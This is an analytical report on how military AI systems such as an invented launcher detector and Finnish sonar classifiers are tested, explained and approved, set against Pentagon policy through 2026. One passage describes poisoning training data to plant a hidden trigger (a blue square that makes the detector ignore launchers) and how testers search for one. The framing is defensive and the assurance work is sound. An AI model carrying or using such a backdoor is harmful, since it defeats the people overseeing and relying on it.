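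Test results are less useful after a wrongful strike. They can show that the decision to use the system was reasonable, but an investigator also has to find out what went wrong and whether it will happen again. Wood's exception for troubleshooters covers part of this work, so he and the supporters of explicability disagree more about what must be in place before a weapon goes into service than about inquiries.

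### An explanation also needs testing

Explanations would answer these objections only if they were faithful, and testers would have to establish that. To show with 95 per cent confidence that explanations identify the right cue at least 99 per cent of the time, they would again need 299 trials without an error. Each trial would be harder to mark than a trial of the detector, because a patrol can find out whether a vehicle was a launcher, but testers have to alter images and run the detector again to find out which cue caused the score.

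Porter and colleagues accept this extra work. They want testers to obtain a model of how a system makes its decisions, then verify and validate that model before drawing conclusions from it. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* argues that armed forces need both better testing and better explanations, and that both are far less mature than the technology they are meant to support.

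The extra burden applies mainly to explanations meant for operators, who need to know in advance that the explanations are usually right. Testers can check each explanation by experiment as they work. Explanation is therefore most useful to people who also have time to test, and least useful as a substitute for testing.

### Which systems can testing cover?

| System | What testing can establish | Most useful explanation |
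|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gun defending a ship | Most of what its crew needs, in familiar conditions | The rule, if it is too broad |
| Launcher detector | Accuracy in terrain like the test images | Which cues it uses, for testers |
| Software that ranks people as threats | Little, if nobody knows the right answers | The evidence about each person, for commanders and lawyers |
| Learned flight software | A lot in simulation, less in the air | Which situations change its choices, for developers |
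| Language model or agent | Performance on a narrow task | Which source or step caused an error, for investigators |

Wood's argument is strongest for the gun, because it has few inputs and over open sea will rarely meet anything its designers did not foresee. But someone must first establish that a system is this simple. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre had counted several hundred that did. They suspect budgets or politics may have played a part.

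His argument is weakest for software that ranks people as threats. A trial needs a known right answer, and often nobody can establish whether a person on the list was a threat. Comparing the software's rankings with analysts' judgements measures only how closely the two agree. Testing cannot replace explanation here, because the ranking can be checked only against the evidence about each person.

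Language models are hard to test thoroughly because no test can cover all the text they might receive, and their explanations of themselves may be false. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, argues for narrowing the task. He wants the Pentagon to score each model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and approve it only for that use. General models might direct the workflow, but specialised and separately tested tools would do the work. He does not mention explanation. His proposal would make testing far more manageable, though users would have to keep to the approved task, and they could easily stray from it if they all had a chatbot at their desks.

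### DARPA's search for mathematical guarantees

A third possibility is to prove how a system will perform in cases that nobody has tested. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) invited proposals for a programme to attempt this with generative AI and stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI can and cannot do "do not currently exist". *AIQ*, the programme's web page, criticises giving AI systems quizzes like those people take. A model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong after a simple rewording.

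One mathematical tool that DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here f is the model, x is an input that testers have tried, y is one they haven't, and d is the distance between them. L is a fixed number that somebody has to prove for the model. Suppose the launcher detector scores a test image at 0.95 and L is 0.05. Every image within two units of it must then score at least 0.85, which is above the detector's threshold of 0.8. The guarantee would cover a vast number of untested images without any explanation of the model. But distance usually means difference in pixels, and a new camera angle changes almost all of them, so the guarantee would probably stop applying well before the drone reached the wood.

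The programme has three levels of ambition. At the lowest, researchers must predict a model's results on specific problems it has not yet been tested on, each to within 5 per cent of the actual value. The next level concerns whole classes of problems. At the highest, researchers work out which model design would best handle a given class of problems. The evaluations use openly available models such as Llama, so a success would not immediately apply to a military system.

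Results so far are modest. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build MAGNET, a toolkit that will check the theorists' predictions against full-scale models and large datasets. A NeurIPS workshop accepted Kitware's paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims for a system and under what constraints. The cards would make claims easier to check but do not guarantee anything.

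Patrick Shafto, who manages the programme, reviewed its first year in a 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. In the abstract, he refers to "promising avenues" but still says that there is essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how AI models will perform in deployment. The programme does not appear to have produced a guarantee for any military system yet. It was announced with two planned phases of 18 months each. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) dates one contract, with the research institute SRI International, to 15 May 2025, so work on that schedule would continue until about May 2028.

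## What would an assessment of architecture, data and algorithms involve?

Nobody can yet guarantee mathematically how a military AI system will perform, so a defence ministry has to judge it on other evidence. It can organise that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, finds that civilian and military testing frameworks largely share this approach. Many civilian frameworks exclude defence, so military testers have to adapt them.

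The claim for the invented launcher detector might be that it helps trained analysts find launchers in open country in summer. Each step of the assessment would then support, narrow or defeat that claim.

### Turning a phrase into a requirement

The phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" in Directive 3000.09 does not specify anything a tester can measure. A testable requirement must state who is asking, what they want to know, how deep the answer must go, how long they have and how testers will score the result.

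Sheh and Monteath classify explanations along three dimensions. Source is whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself, which they call "introspective", or is produced post hoc. Depth is whether it covers only the cues in the input (an attribute explanation) or also how training gave those cues their influence (a model explanation). Scope ranges from a single decision to the model's behaviour in general.

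They also distinguish between identifying a cue and showing how the model used it. A heat map over the churned earth only identifies the cue. Testers learn something about how the detector uses the cue if they erase half of the churned earth and the score drops below 0.8.

Requirements for the launcher detector might look like this, with invented figures:

| Who asks | Question | Depth and scope | Time | Pass mark |
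|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Did this score depend mainly on the vehicle or on its surroundings? | Cues behind one output | 60 seconds | Right for 90% of images where testers know the answer |
| Tester | Which changes of terrain, season or angle move a score across 0.8? | How the model uses cues in general | Two weeks | Predicts the result for 95% of newly edited images |
| Investigator | What in the training led to this error, and where else will it recur? | Origin of the cues, for one error and similar cases | Three months | Traces 8 of 10 faults that testers planted |

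The analyst's question has two possible answers, so someone who guessed would be right about half the time. Testers should also show the images to analysts who get no explanation. If those analysts are right 88 per cent of the time, and analysts who get the explanation are right 90 per cent of the time, the explanation has contributed very little.

The table omits source because it causes the most trouble. Sheh and Monteath think investigators need an introspective explanation, which a neural network cannot fully provide. They advise "extreme caution" in using such models for this purpose, since checking them depends at least partly on statistics, but they don't rule them out. A ministry that writes the investigator's requirement before choosing a model can still buy a more readable one. If it waits until after signing the contract, it will probably have to settle for experiments on a saved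 copy of the network.

### Architecture: the parts and what passes between them

The assessors start with a diagram that shows which parts of the system engineers wrote and which parts a machine learned. In the launcher detector, camera software compresses the image, the network scores it, a written rule discards scores of 0.8 or below, and a display draws the boxes. The network is the only learned part, but if the compression blurs launch tubes, the network will miss launchers and an explanation of the network alone may not reveal why.

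The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI, in which testers try a system in realistic conditions. It states that a system will probably contain several models, each with its own training data, and requires testers to consider both the individual models and their combined results. Testers must also consider what changes when engineers compress or convert a model to run on different hardware. Such changes matter for explanation too, because a heat map produced on the developer's workstation may describe a slightly different network from the one on the drone.

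The assessors then look at what each part passes to the next. If the display draws the same box for a score of 0.81 as for 0.99, the analyst misses the warning in the lower score. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues) describes a similar problem in cyber defence, where AI tools often report a suspicious sign without its context. A better display may be enough to correct this.

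The log should contain the image, the software versions, the score, the threshold, any explanation shown on screen and what the analyst did next. To test the log, a team that did not build the system could pick 50 past alerts at random and try to reproduce them. The system fails this step if the team gets different outputs or cannot tell which version of the network was running.

Someone also has to watch the system once it is in service. Lavigne and colleagues, who work for NATO and for defence institutions in several member states, propose giving this job to the security centres that already monitor military networks. They point out that developers often do not know how a customer will use a system, and in secret work may not be allowed to know. The centres' staff could return to an earlier model, quarantine suspect data or order retraining, but they would need some knowledge of how the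 models work. The proposal comes from a position paper and is not supported by a trial.

### Data: origin, coverage and labels

The Pentagon's manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with testers to measure what the finished model can do. Testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves. It must not share any items with the others, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and account for erroneous inputs.

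With video, it is not enough for the training and test sets to share no images, because a detector trained on one frame of a lorry will probably recognise the same lorry in a frame taken a second later. Testers should therefore withhold whole flights from training, preferably over places that do not appear in the training data.

The next step is to assess coverage. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the dataset. The launcher detector's dataset might include images of woodland and images of snow but none of snowy woodland. If the army plans to use the detector in snowy woodland, it fails this step for that use, whatever its average accuracy.

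Each dataset also needs a data card, a short document that records where the data came from, how people labelled them and their intended use. The card should also cover any earlier model the developers built on. Vasankari visited the Kyiv region in July 2025 and found that all the firms he met that were developing automated tracking and engagement had adapted YOLO, a family of object detectors, or something similar. A card that listed only a firm's own drone footage would omit the original model's training data.

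Labels need checking because the network will copy their mistakes. Suppose two analysts label the same 100 images, and each marks 10 as launchers but only 6 of these are the same. They agree on 92 images, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each marked 10 images at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

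κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The analysts agreed on fewer than half of the 14 images that at least one of them marked as a launcher, so a network trained on one analyst's labels would learn different criteria for a launcher than a network trained on the other's.

The manual allows synthetic data in both training and independent testing, but test plans must state which data are real, so assessors can score the two separately. A detector that finds 95 per cent of launchers in synthetic images but only 70 per cent in real ones may have learned features that appear only in the synthetic images.

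Data also change after a system enters service. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and testers must make sure that drift in the data is detected promptly. If woodland made up 1 per cent of the training images but suddenly made up half of the images the drone sent, a simple count would be enough to detect the change before any patrol had checked a vehicle, though not to measure how much accuracy had fallen.

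### Finnish sonar images

The sonar study in Vasankari's dissertation shows how data can limit a system. He and three colleagues trained models to sort 1,299 side-scan sonar images of the seabed from the Finnish Navy into mines, mine-like contacts, rocks and wrecks. They tried two classical methods, two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A combination of three models, weighted by another network, performed best.

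That combination classified 73.29 per cent of the images correctly. The dissertation's abstract calls this "model failure due to poor-quality sensor data", but the fuller account describes the individual models' results as modest and the combination as a significant improvement. It seems fairer to say that the data limited the classifier's accuracy.

The researchers compared several models on only one dataset, so they cannot separate the effects of poor images, too few images and a cluttered seabed. Vasankari notes that studies with cleaner or synthetic data report higher accuracy, which fits his explanation, but those studies may also have set easier tasks. Running the same models on better images of the same seabed would test his explanation more directly.

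The choice of categories also affected the result. The 73.29 per cent figure comes from a version of the task that merged mines with mine-like contacts, to reflect the navy's procedures. Merging them makes sense if a crew will inspect anything suspicious anyway, but the figure then doesn't measure whether the system can tell a mine from an object that resembles one. It also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed mines, which matter far more than a rock mistaken for a wreck.

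The researchers also demonstrated that heat maps could be added to show operators which parts of an image led to a classification. An assessor would still need to know whether the maps were faithful and whether operators found more mines with them.

### Algorithm: confidence, faithfulness and stability

A model can be hard to understand even if it belongs to a type considered readable, such as a decision tree. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a tree that has to learn whether one quantity is larger than another. A person could express this in a few words, such as "the load is longer than the cab", but a tree that checks one measurement at a time can only approximate it with many if-then rules. Those rules may be no more informative to a reader than a neural network's weights. Assessors should give people the tree and test whether they can predict its output for new cases.

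They should then compare the model's confidence with its results. If the supplier presents the score as a probability, a simple check is:

gap = | average score − share of alerts that are right |

Suppose the launcher detector sends 300 alerts with an average score of 0.90. In open country, 243 of 270 are right, and in woodland 15 of 30 are:

all alerts: | 0.90 − 258/300 | = 0.04

woodland only: | 0.90 − 15/30 | = 0.40

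The overall gap looks acceptable because woodland contributes so few alerts. Assessors should therefore calculate the gap for each kind of terrain and fail the system wherever the gap is large. The US Air Force's experimental target recogniser had a gap of roughly 0.65 with an unfamiliar sensor.

Explanations need their own tests. One test is to scramble the network's weights, and a harder one is to plant a cue in the training data. Engineers train a copy of the detector on images in which a small grey square appears in the corner whenever there is a launcher. They remove the square from some new images to confirm that the copy relies on it, then apply the explanation method to the copy. The method fails if it highlights the launcher and ignores the square.

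Another way to expose a bad model is to remove the evidence it is supposed to use. Vasankari cites research in which language models answered medical questions correctly even after researchers removed the images the questions were about. Testers could blank out the vehicle in each picture and count how often the detector still reports a launcher.

Stability is easier to measure. Testers can run a method such as LIME twice on the same image and compare the regions it names:

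overlap = regions named in both runs / regions named in either run

If two runs each name three regions and two of them match, the overlap is two shared regions out of four distinct ones, or 0.5. An analyst who reloaded the page and got a different reason would be right to distrust both reasons. High overlap is only weak evidence for a method, though, because a method that always outlined the vehicle would score perfectly.

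These results apply only to one version of the model. The manual warns that training several times on the same data can produce different models, so a retrained detector needs new tests even if its training images have not changed. Sheh and Monteath add that retraining on the misclassified examples may not be enough for some uses, because the owner may need proof that the model no longer makes similar errors and still correctly classifies the examples it got right before. Testers could rerun a fixed set of past successes and failures on every version, which would provide some evidence of this but not proof.

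### Searching for a hidden trigger

Suppose an enemy agent slipped images of launchers with a blue square on the roof into the training set, labelled as lorries. The detector might learn to ignore any launcher with such a square and behave normally otherwise. Testing on withheld images would not expose this, because the testers would have no reason to include blue squares. A data card might help if it recorded who had supplied each batch.

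Some of the best evidence for explanation tools comes from here, since a person using Carnegie Mellon's tool did better than automated detectors alone. For the launcher detector, the tool might highlight a patch of blue that lowers the score. The tester would paste the patch onto other launchers, and if the detector's boxes vanished, she would have found the trigger. Sheh and Monteath also consider heat maps useful for detecting images that someone has altered to fool a network.

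A search that finds no trigger is harder to interpret, because it may have missed one that is a faint pattern across the whole image or a combination of ordinary objects. Assessors can estimate how good their search is by poisoning some copies of the detector and giving them to the search team mixed with clean copies. If the team finds 8 of 10 poisoned copies and wrongly flags 1 of 10 clean ones, a negative result is some evidence that the detector has no trigger, at least of the kinds planted. If a trigger is confirmed, the system should fail the assessment until its owners know how the trigger got there.

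The manual requires tests of how a system survives attack to cover data poisoning, attempts to deceive the model and attempts to extract information from it. Program managers must also give the test team access to the developer's datasets and trained models, along with the necessary data rights. Anyone who wants to check a supplier's explanations will need the same access.

### A trial with trained analysts

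The last step is to test whether the system works when its users operate it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

The manual goes further on this than the policies above it. Testers must evaluate interpretability, how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Tests must include cases where the system operates outside the conditions it was built for. The manual sets no pass mark for any of this, so each test team must choose its own.

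A trial of the launcher detector would need three groups of trained analysts. The first would search the images unaided, the second would have the detector's boxes, and the third would have the boxes and an explanation of each. All the analysts would have a minute per image and other duties, as on a real shift.

Wrong alerts should be about as rare in the trial as in service. If 10 per cent are wrong, an analyst who sees 50 alerts will see only five wrong ones, so each group would need 20 analysts to provide 100 observations of how it handles errors. Making half of the alerts wrong would require fewer analysts, but it would teach them to be suspicious. Part of the trial should move from open country to woodland without warning, since a useful explanation ought to make people reject more alerts there.

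The commander should decide before the trial how much worse it is to report a lorry as a launcher than to miss a launcher. If analysts who see the detector's boxes do no better than those who don't, the detector fails for this use, even if it did well on the test images. If the boxes help but explanations add nothing, the army could field the detector without explanations, as long as testers and investigators have what they need. If explanations make analysts' results worse, the designers should remove them from the analyst's screen.

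### Manuals, toolkits and white papers

No existing instrument covers this whole sequence. The Pentagon's manual comes closest, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature. It therefore leaves out learned flight software, chatbots and agents based on language models. It still lists hallucinations, a fault of generative AI, among the conditions that test plans must allow for.

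The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and still appears to be in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records no change to the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98, between then and April 2026. The Department of War's instruction *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), issued in July, still relies on 5000.98 and two related manuals.

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. A second Department of Defense guidebook (2025), dated September, does the same for autonomous systems.

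The standing of the Responsible AI Toolkit is less clear. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, CDAO, announced it in November 2023 and still listed it in December 2025. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the AI strategy the Pentagon published a month later leaves out ethical use. In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office and moved to a new website, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). None of this withdraws the toolkit. But the test manual refers to it for the details of assessing the five ethical principles, so if it lapsed, testers would still have to assess the principles, with little guidance on how.

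The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding white paper that governments may use as a reference. Specialists from arms companies, research institutes and defence ministries wrote it as "food for thought". It is broader than the American manual because it also covers acquisition, law, ethics and human factors. It describes a W-shaped development process, in which engineers work through the model first on development computers and then on the hardware that will run it in service. An annex from the agency sets out ten steps, with a review and a period of testing after each phase.

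The white paper also recommends relying more on checks that run while a system operates. This would suit the launcher detector, which could warn the analyst whenever an image looked unlike its training data. The paper calls for a standard way to evaluate general-purpose generative AI in defence, so Europe, like the United States, lacks one for the kind of AI that military staff use most.

Britain's JSP 936 binds the ministry's own teams, so it has more force than the white paper. It at least establishes who is accountable for accepting a system. Because the principles behind it allow an audit of outputs, a British team could skip much of the work on heat maps if its test results were good enough.

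### A verdict on the launcher detector

An assessment of the invented detector might produce these results:

| Step | Evidence | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Outside team replays 50 alerts | All 50 match, but the display hides the scores | Show the score beside each box |
| Data | Image counts by terrain and season | Few woodland images, none in winter | No approval for woodland |
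| Algorithm | Edited images, confidence gaps and a trigger search | Relies partly on churned earth; no trigger found | Retrain with dummies on churned earth, then repeat the tests |
| Users | Trial with one minute per image | A note that the terrain is unfamiliar helps more than a heat map | Keep the note and drop the map |

If the retrained detector passed, the army could then approve it for open country in summer. A supplier would probably make a broader claim, but the evidence supports this one. The testers would keep the heat maps for their own experiments. If the unit later moved to a wooded area, its commander would know that the approval did not apply there, without having to understand the network.

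### Missing metrics, data and right answers

Much of this sequence depends on measures that each team would have to invent. Sheh and Monteath leave metrics for explanations to future work, and at least one widely used measure does not distinguish good heat-map methods from bad ones. If two suppliers each claim that their explanations are 90 per cent faithful, a ministry can compare the claims only if both used the same test. A web page from the Department of Defense's testing office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. *From transparency to trust* outlines a doctoral project on designing and evaluating explanations for military object detectors. The launcher detector needs this work, but the project is still in progress.

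Representative data are also scarce. According to the European annex, developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, isolated from the real world. Vasankari found no common military benchmarks and argues that armed forces need their own. He also warns that developers may all converge on whatever the benchmark rewards, and that a decision support system could score lower for proposing a plan that was new and better. Secrecy makes sharing difficult, since a collection of launcher images reveals what an army has managed to photograph. The manual describes a "trusted agent" who helps to maintain the withheld test data. Such an agent could get round the secrecy problem by running every supplier's model on the same secret images and releasing only the scores.

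Correct answers against which to check the system's alerts and explanations are the hardest thing to obtain. A patrol can sometimes check whether a vehicle was a launcher, but in wartime patrols will never reach many of the alerts, and the ones they do check may be the easiest to reach. Testers can check explanations against cues they have planted, but only for the kinds of cue they think of planting. For example, a method that reliably finds a grey square in the corner of an image may still miss a detector's dependence on the angle of the light.

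## What keeps explanation research out of fielded systems, and what could move it there?

Researchers have tested most explanation methods on public photographs, strategy games or tables of civilian data. Armed forces use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that defence ministries adopted from NASA, to describe how far such a result is from service. Level 1 means that scientists have observed a basic principle, and level 9 means that a system has worked successfully in operations.

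The level depends on the intended use. Grad-CAM is a familiar tool for engineers who debug image classifiers, but as a display for a drone analyst it could still be at level 3 or 4. For a tool that explains the invented launcher detector's alerts, the steps in the United States would look roughly like this:

| Levels | What developers must show | Who usually pays | Who decides whether it continues |
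|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The method works in principle | Military basic-research offices, DARPA, NSF | Research managers |
| 4–5 | It works in the laboratory, then on realistic images and hardware | DARPA, service laboratories | The agency's or laboratory's project manager |
| 6–7 | A prototype works in realistic conditions, then with a unit | Service laboratories, competitions, programme offices | The programme office that would buy it |
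| 8 | The finished system passes its tests and security checks | The programme office | Test, security and acquisition officials |
| 9 | It works in operations | The service that uses it | Commanders |

Early-stage research can get long-term funding. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes a five-year, $7.5 million Pentagon award for university research on combining machine learning with logical rules, partly to make AI more transparent. The project doesn't need a military buyer, and the team will release open-source software and try it on examples such as autonomous systems and emergency response.

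An explanation tool needs a buyer at around level 6. By then the research agency has usually spent its money, and a programme office has to pay for engineering, tests and support from a budget it began planning about two years earlier. That office typically manages a vehicle or an aircraft, and AI is only one of its concerns. Courtney (2026), a US naval officer, finds in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that AI tends to enter the Army as a component of such a platform, whose managers shape the contract and the tests. A tool that could explain the detectors on six kinds of vehicle might therefore need six buyers.

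### DARPA's prototypes and the DAIS alliance

DARPA's explainable AI programme ended in 2021. Its teams had worked mainly with games, medical images and public photographs, which puts most of their prototypes at about level 3 or 4. Kitware collected some of the software in an open-source Explainable AI Toolkit, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office later paid for work on its heat-map tools as part of a software suite for testers. This modest success fits the view that such methods are more useful to engineers than to operators. The programme's own results stop in 2021, so they don't cover any later adoption of the prototypes by military units.

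The second large effort was DAIS ITA, a research alliance that included IBM, Cardiff University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the British and American military laboratories Dstl and ARL. DAIS ITA's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* starts from the problem that coalition troops will have to use their partners' AI at short notice, and that this AI may keep learning during the operation. The researchers concluded that users need to see what a system has learned and the limits of its knowledge. They defined six roles that people can have in relation to a system and wrote a scenario for each.

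When asked which explanations they preferred, participants chose similar examples for images, audio and sensor data, and LIME for text. These preferences don't show which explanations improved decisions.

The alliance did involve soldiers. *Exploring the future of Explainable AI solutions with military stakeholders* (Braines, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop in which British military experts considered what AI might realistically do between 2030 and 2050. That helps researchers choose topics, but a programme office cannot use it to write next year's contract.

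Under "readiness", DAIS ITA lists high-level design requirements, a framework for building and testing military AI, and a presentation at AI Fest 3, a British defence event. It adds that researchers and developers embraced the concepts, but it doesn't name any fielded system that uses them. The ideas may have influenced later projects without credit, but going by this account, the work stopped at about level 2 or 3.

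### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Anyone trying to move explanation tools toward the field now faces a policy designed for speed. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make it possible for the forces to have the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

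The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with data sharing, security approval, contracting and hiring. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats barriers in most of these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Directive 3000.09's clause on explainable technology is policy rather than statute, so in principle the board could waive it.

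The strategy justifies this by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

There is good evidence that delay in approving updates can be dangerous. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army Journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes how new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the software on small Ukrainian drones in 2022. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained the model on new images and had a working update on the drones within days. If the update had taken six months to approve, the drones would have been unable to find the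 enemy during that time.

Suppose an enemy changes how it hides its launchers, and the launcher detector now finds only 60 in every 100. A retrained version finds 85. For each month that further study delays the retrained version, the old one misses 25 more launchers in every 100 than the new one would, and some of those will fire. The delay is justified only if the study has a reasonable chance of finding a fault that would do more harm than the missed launchers.

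Speed could also help explanation research directly. The strategy is to put software in operators' hands early and get feedback within days, whereas researchers seldom get to watch real operators use their tools. War on the Rocks criticises the strategy for neglecting testing, but agrees that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone long ago.

The argument is strongest for an update like the Ukrainian one, where engineers knew what had changed and could check that the new version recognised it. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that staff use for hundreds of tasks, since a new release may be better at most of them and worse at one nobody has checked. West and colleagues themselves warn that improvised updates can miss quality checks and leave units with incompatible versions.

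It is also unclear how much work the strategy has accelerated. It created seven priority projects and required each to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months, by 9 July. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status, but this is only one commentary's account, and the strategy did not require the demonstrations to be public. One of the seven, the GenAI.mil portal, was running before the strategy appeared. Progress is harder to judge for projects such as Agent Network, which is meant to supply AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes and for which outsiders have no results.

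### No measurable requirement

The Department of War strategy uses the word "interpretable" once, to describe the results that a deterrence project's "dynamic pressure" on adversaries should have, not to describe software. Officials will measure the projects by how fast they deploy AI, how often people use it and how it affects missions, and the last two measures will largely determine future funding. A manager who delayed a model for a month to improve its explanations would look slower, and the explanations would count only if they changed how much people used the model or how well a mission went.

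The older texts don't help much either, because Directive 3000.09 requires explainable technology but sets no threshold for it. A supplier bidding for a contract has little reason to spend money on a quality the buyer won't score.

In the defence act for the 2026 financial year, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a common framework for assessing AI models. As Courtney summarises the act, the framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. Explanation is not on the list, but the testing procedures could include it. If they set a requirement as specific as the one for the launcher detector's analyst, suppliers would know what to build.

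### Public data and field hardware

Many university researchers have no access to classified imagery, so they develop their methods on public datasets. A method that highlights the right part of a bird may do badly on a thermal image of a vehicle under netting. Such surprises are common in the field. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, because its training data contained nobody moving like that. A team that checked the system's heat maps only on the training data would not have discovered this weakness.

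The January strategy is meant to make Pentagon data easier to get. It gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and it lets the chief digital and AI officer release any Pentagon data to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses his request must justify the refusal within seven days. This helps a cleared engineer at a service laboratory but not a graduate student without a clearance, which War on the Rocks says takes most of a year to get. War on the Rocks also reports that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its supplier contracts did not secure the rights.

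Even data that researchers can access may be hard to use. The services label and store data differently, so a team that wanted to test one explanation method on Army and Navy images would first have to convert one set. Courtney thinks binding standards for data cards would do the most to fix this. Alternatively, the trusted agent who helps maintain the withheld test data could run every method on it, so researchers wouldn't need a clearance or have to convert the data.

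Limited computing power is also an obstacle. Suppose the drone's onboard computer takes 0.02 seconds to score an image. LIME, run on 1,000 altered copies, would take 20 seconds per alert, a third of the minute the analyst has, and the detector could not examine new images in the meantime. The drone could send the image to a larger computer on the ground, but an enemy may be jamming the link. A gradient-based map would be far quicker because it needs only a pass or two through the network. Engineers would be tempted to choose it for its speed, even if another method were more faithful to that detector.

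West and colleagues recommend standard, modular onboard computers across platforms, so that developers know the hardware's limits in advance. The aim is to make models easier to replace, but designers could also reserve some computing capacity for explanation. Adding explanation later would take computing power from the detector.

### Security approval

Before software can run on a US military network, an official must grant it an authority to operate. Courtney reports that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. The process was not designed for a model that the forces must have within 30 days of release.

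According to Courtney, AI software approved for the Army's office network needs a separate assessment for each kind of use in the field, where devices may be offline. An explanation tool for the launcher detector would give the assessors another piece of software to examine, one with access to the model and to secret images. A project manager with a deadline could save weeks by leaving it out.

Congress has legislated for continuous authorisation, in which officials monitor a system instead of recertifying it, and for reciprocity, in which one service accepts another's approval. War on the Rocks calls reciprocity largely aspirational. The Barrier Removal Board can intervene in individual cases, but Courtney objects that it acts only after a delay. He proposes a permanent route with several tiers of certification. Officials might use such a route to approve an explanation tool once for many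 models, then check only its connection to each new model.

Slow paperwork is the obstacle that advocates of speed and advocates of explanation should find easiest to agree on, because it delays both the model and the tools for examining it.

### The suppliers' hold on the models

Some of the best methods for studying a model, including the Jacobian lens and deliberate changes to its internal activity, require access to its weights. Suppliers of frontier models guard those weights closely because they are among the suppliers' most valuable property.

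The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a different kind of control. According to War on the Rocks, the company wanted to keep the ability to limit use of its Claude model for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. The January strategy had already required officials to add "any lawful use" language to all AI service contracts within 180 days.

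Those words settle what the Pentagon may do with a model but don't give it a right to examine the model's internals. A supplier could agree to every lawful use and still refuse all access to the weights. War on the Rocks raises the concern that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose the suppliers that impose the fewest limits, while it can't independently check their products.

Having eight suppliers should strengthen the Pentagon's bargaining position, but it also means there are eight families of models to study. If the Pentagon had built an alarm on Anthropic's lens research and then switched from Claude to Grok, its engineers would have needed another company's permission to derive everything again for the new model.

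The Department of War strategy already includes a partial remedy. It requires managers who buy AI to insist on modular interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its own product without the main contractor's help. A third party could use such an interface to send altered inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is enough for LIME or for replaying an agent's log, but not for gradients or probes. Models with published weights would avoid the problem if one of them were good enough for the task.

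### Models change faster than researchers can study them

According to War on the Rocks, frontier models are updated every few months. If a supplier released a new model every four months, a research team that began a one-year project on the latest one would finish three releases behind. The team's explanation method might still work on the newest model, but someone would have to show that it did, because the best heat-map method for one image model is often not the best for another.

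One answer is to study what has changed instead of starting again. DARPA wants researchers to develop "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions of a model. For the launcher detector, testers could run both versions on the same stored set of 10,000 images. If the versions disagreed on 120 of them, the testers could concentrate their explanation tools on those, and might learn within a day that the new version no longer relied on churned earth but had started to confuse launchers with cranes.

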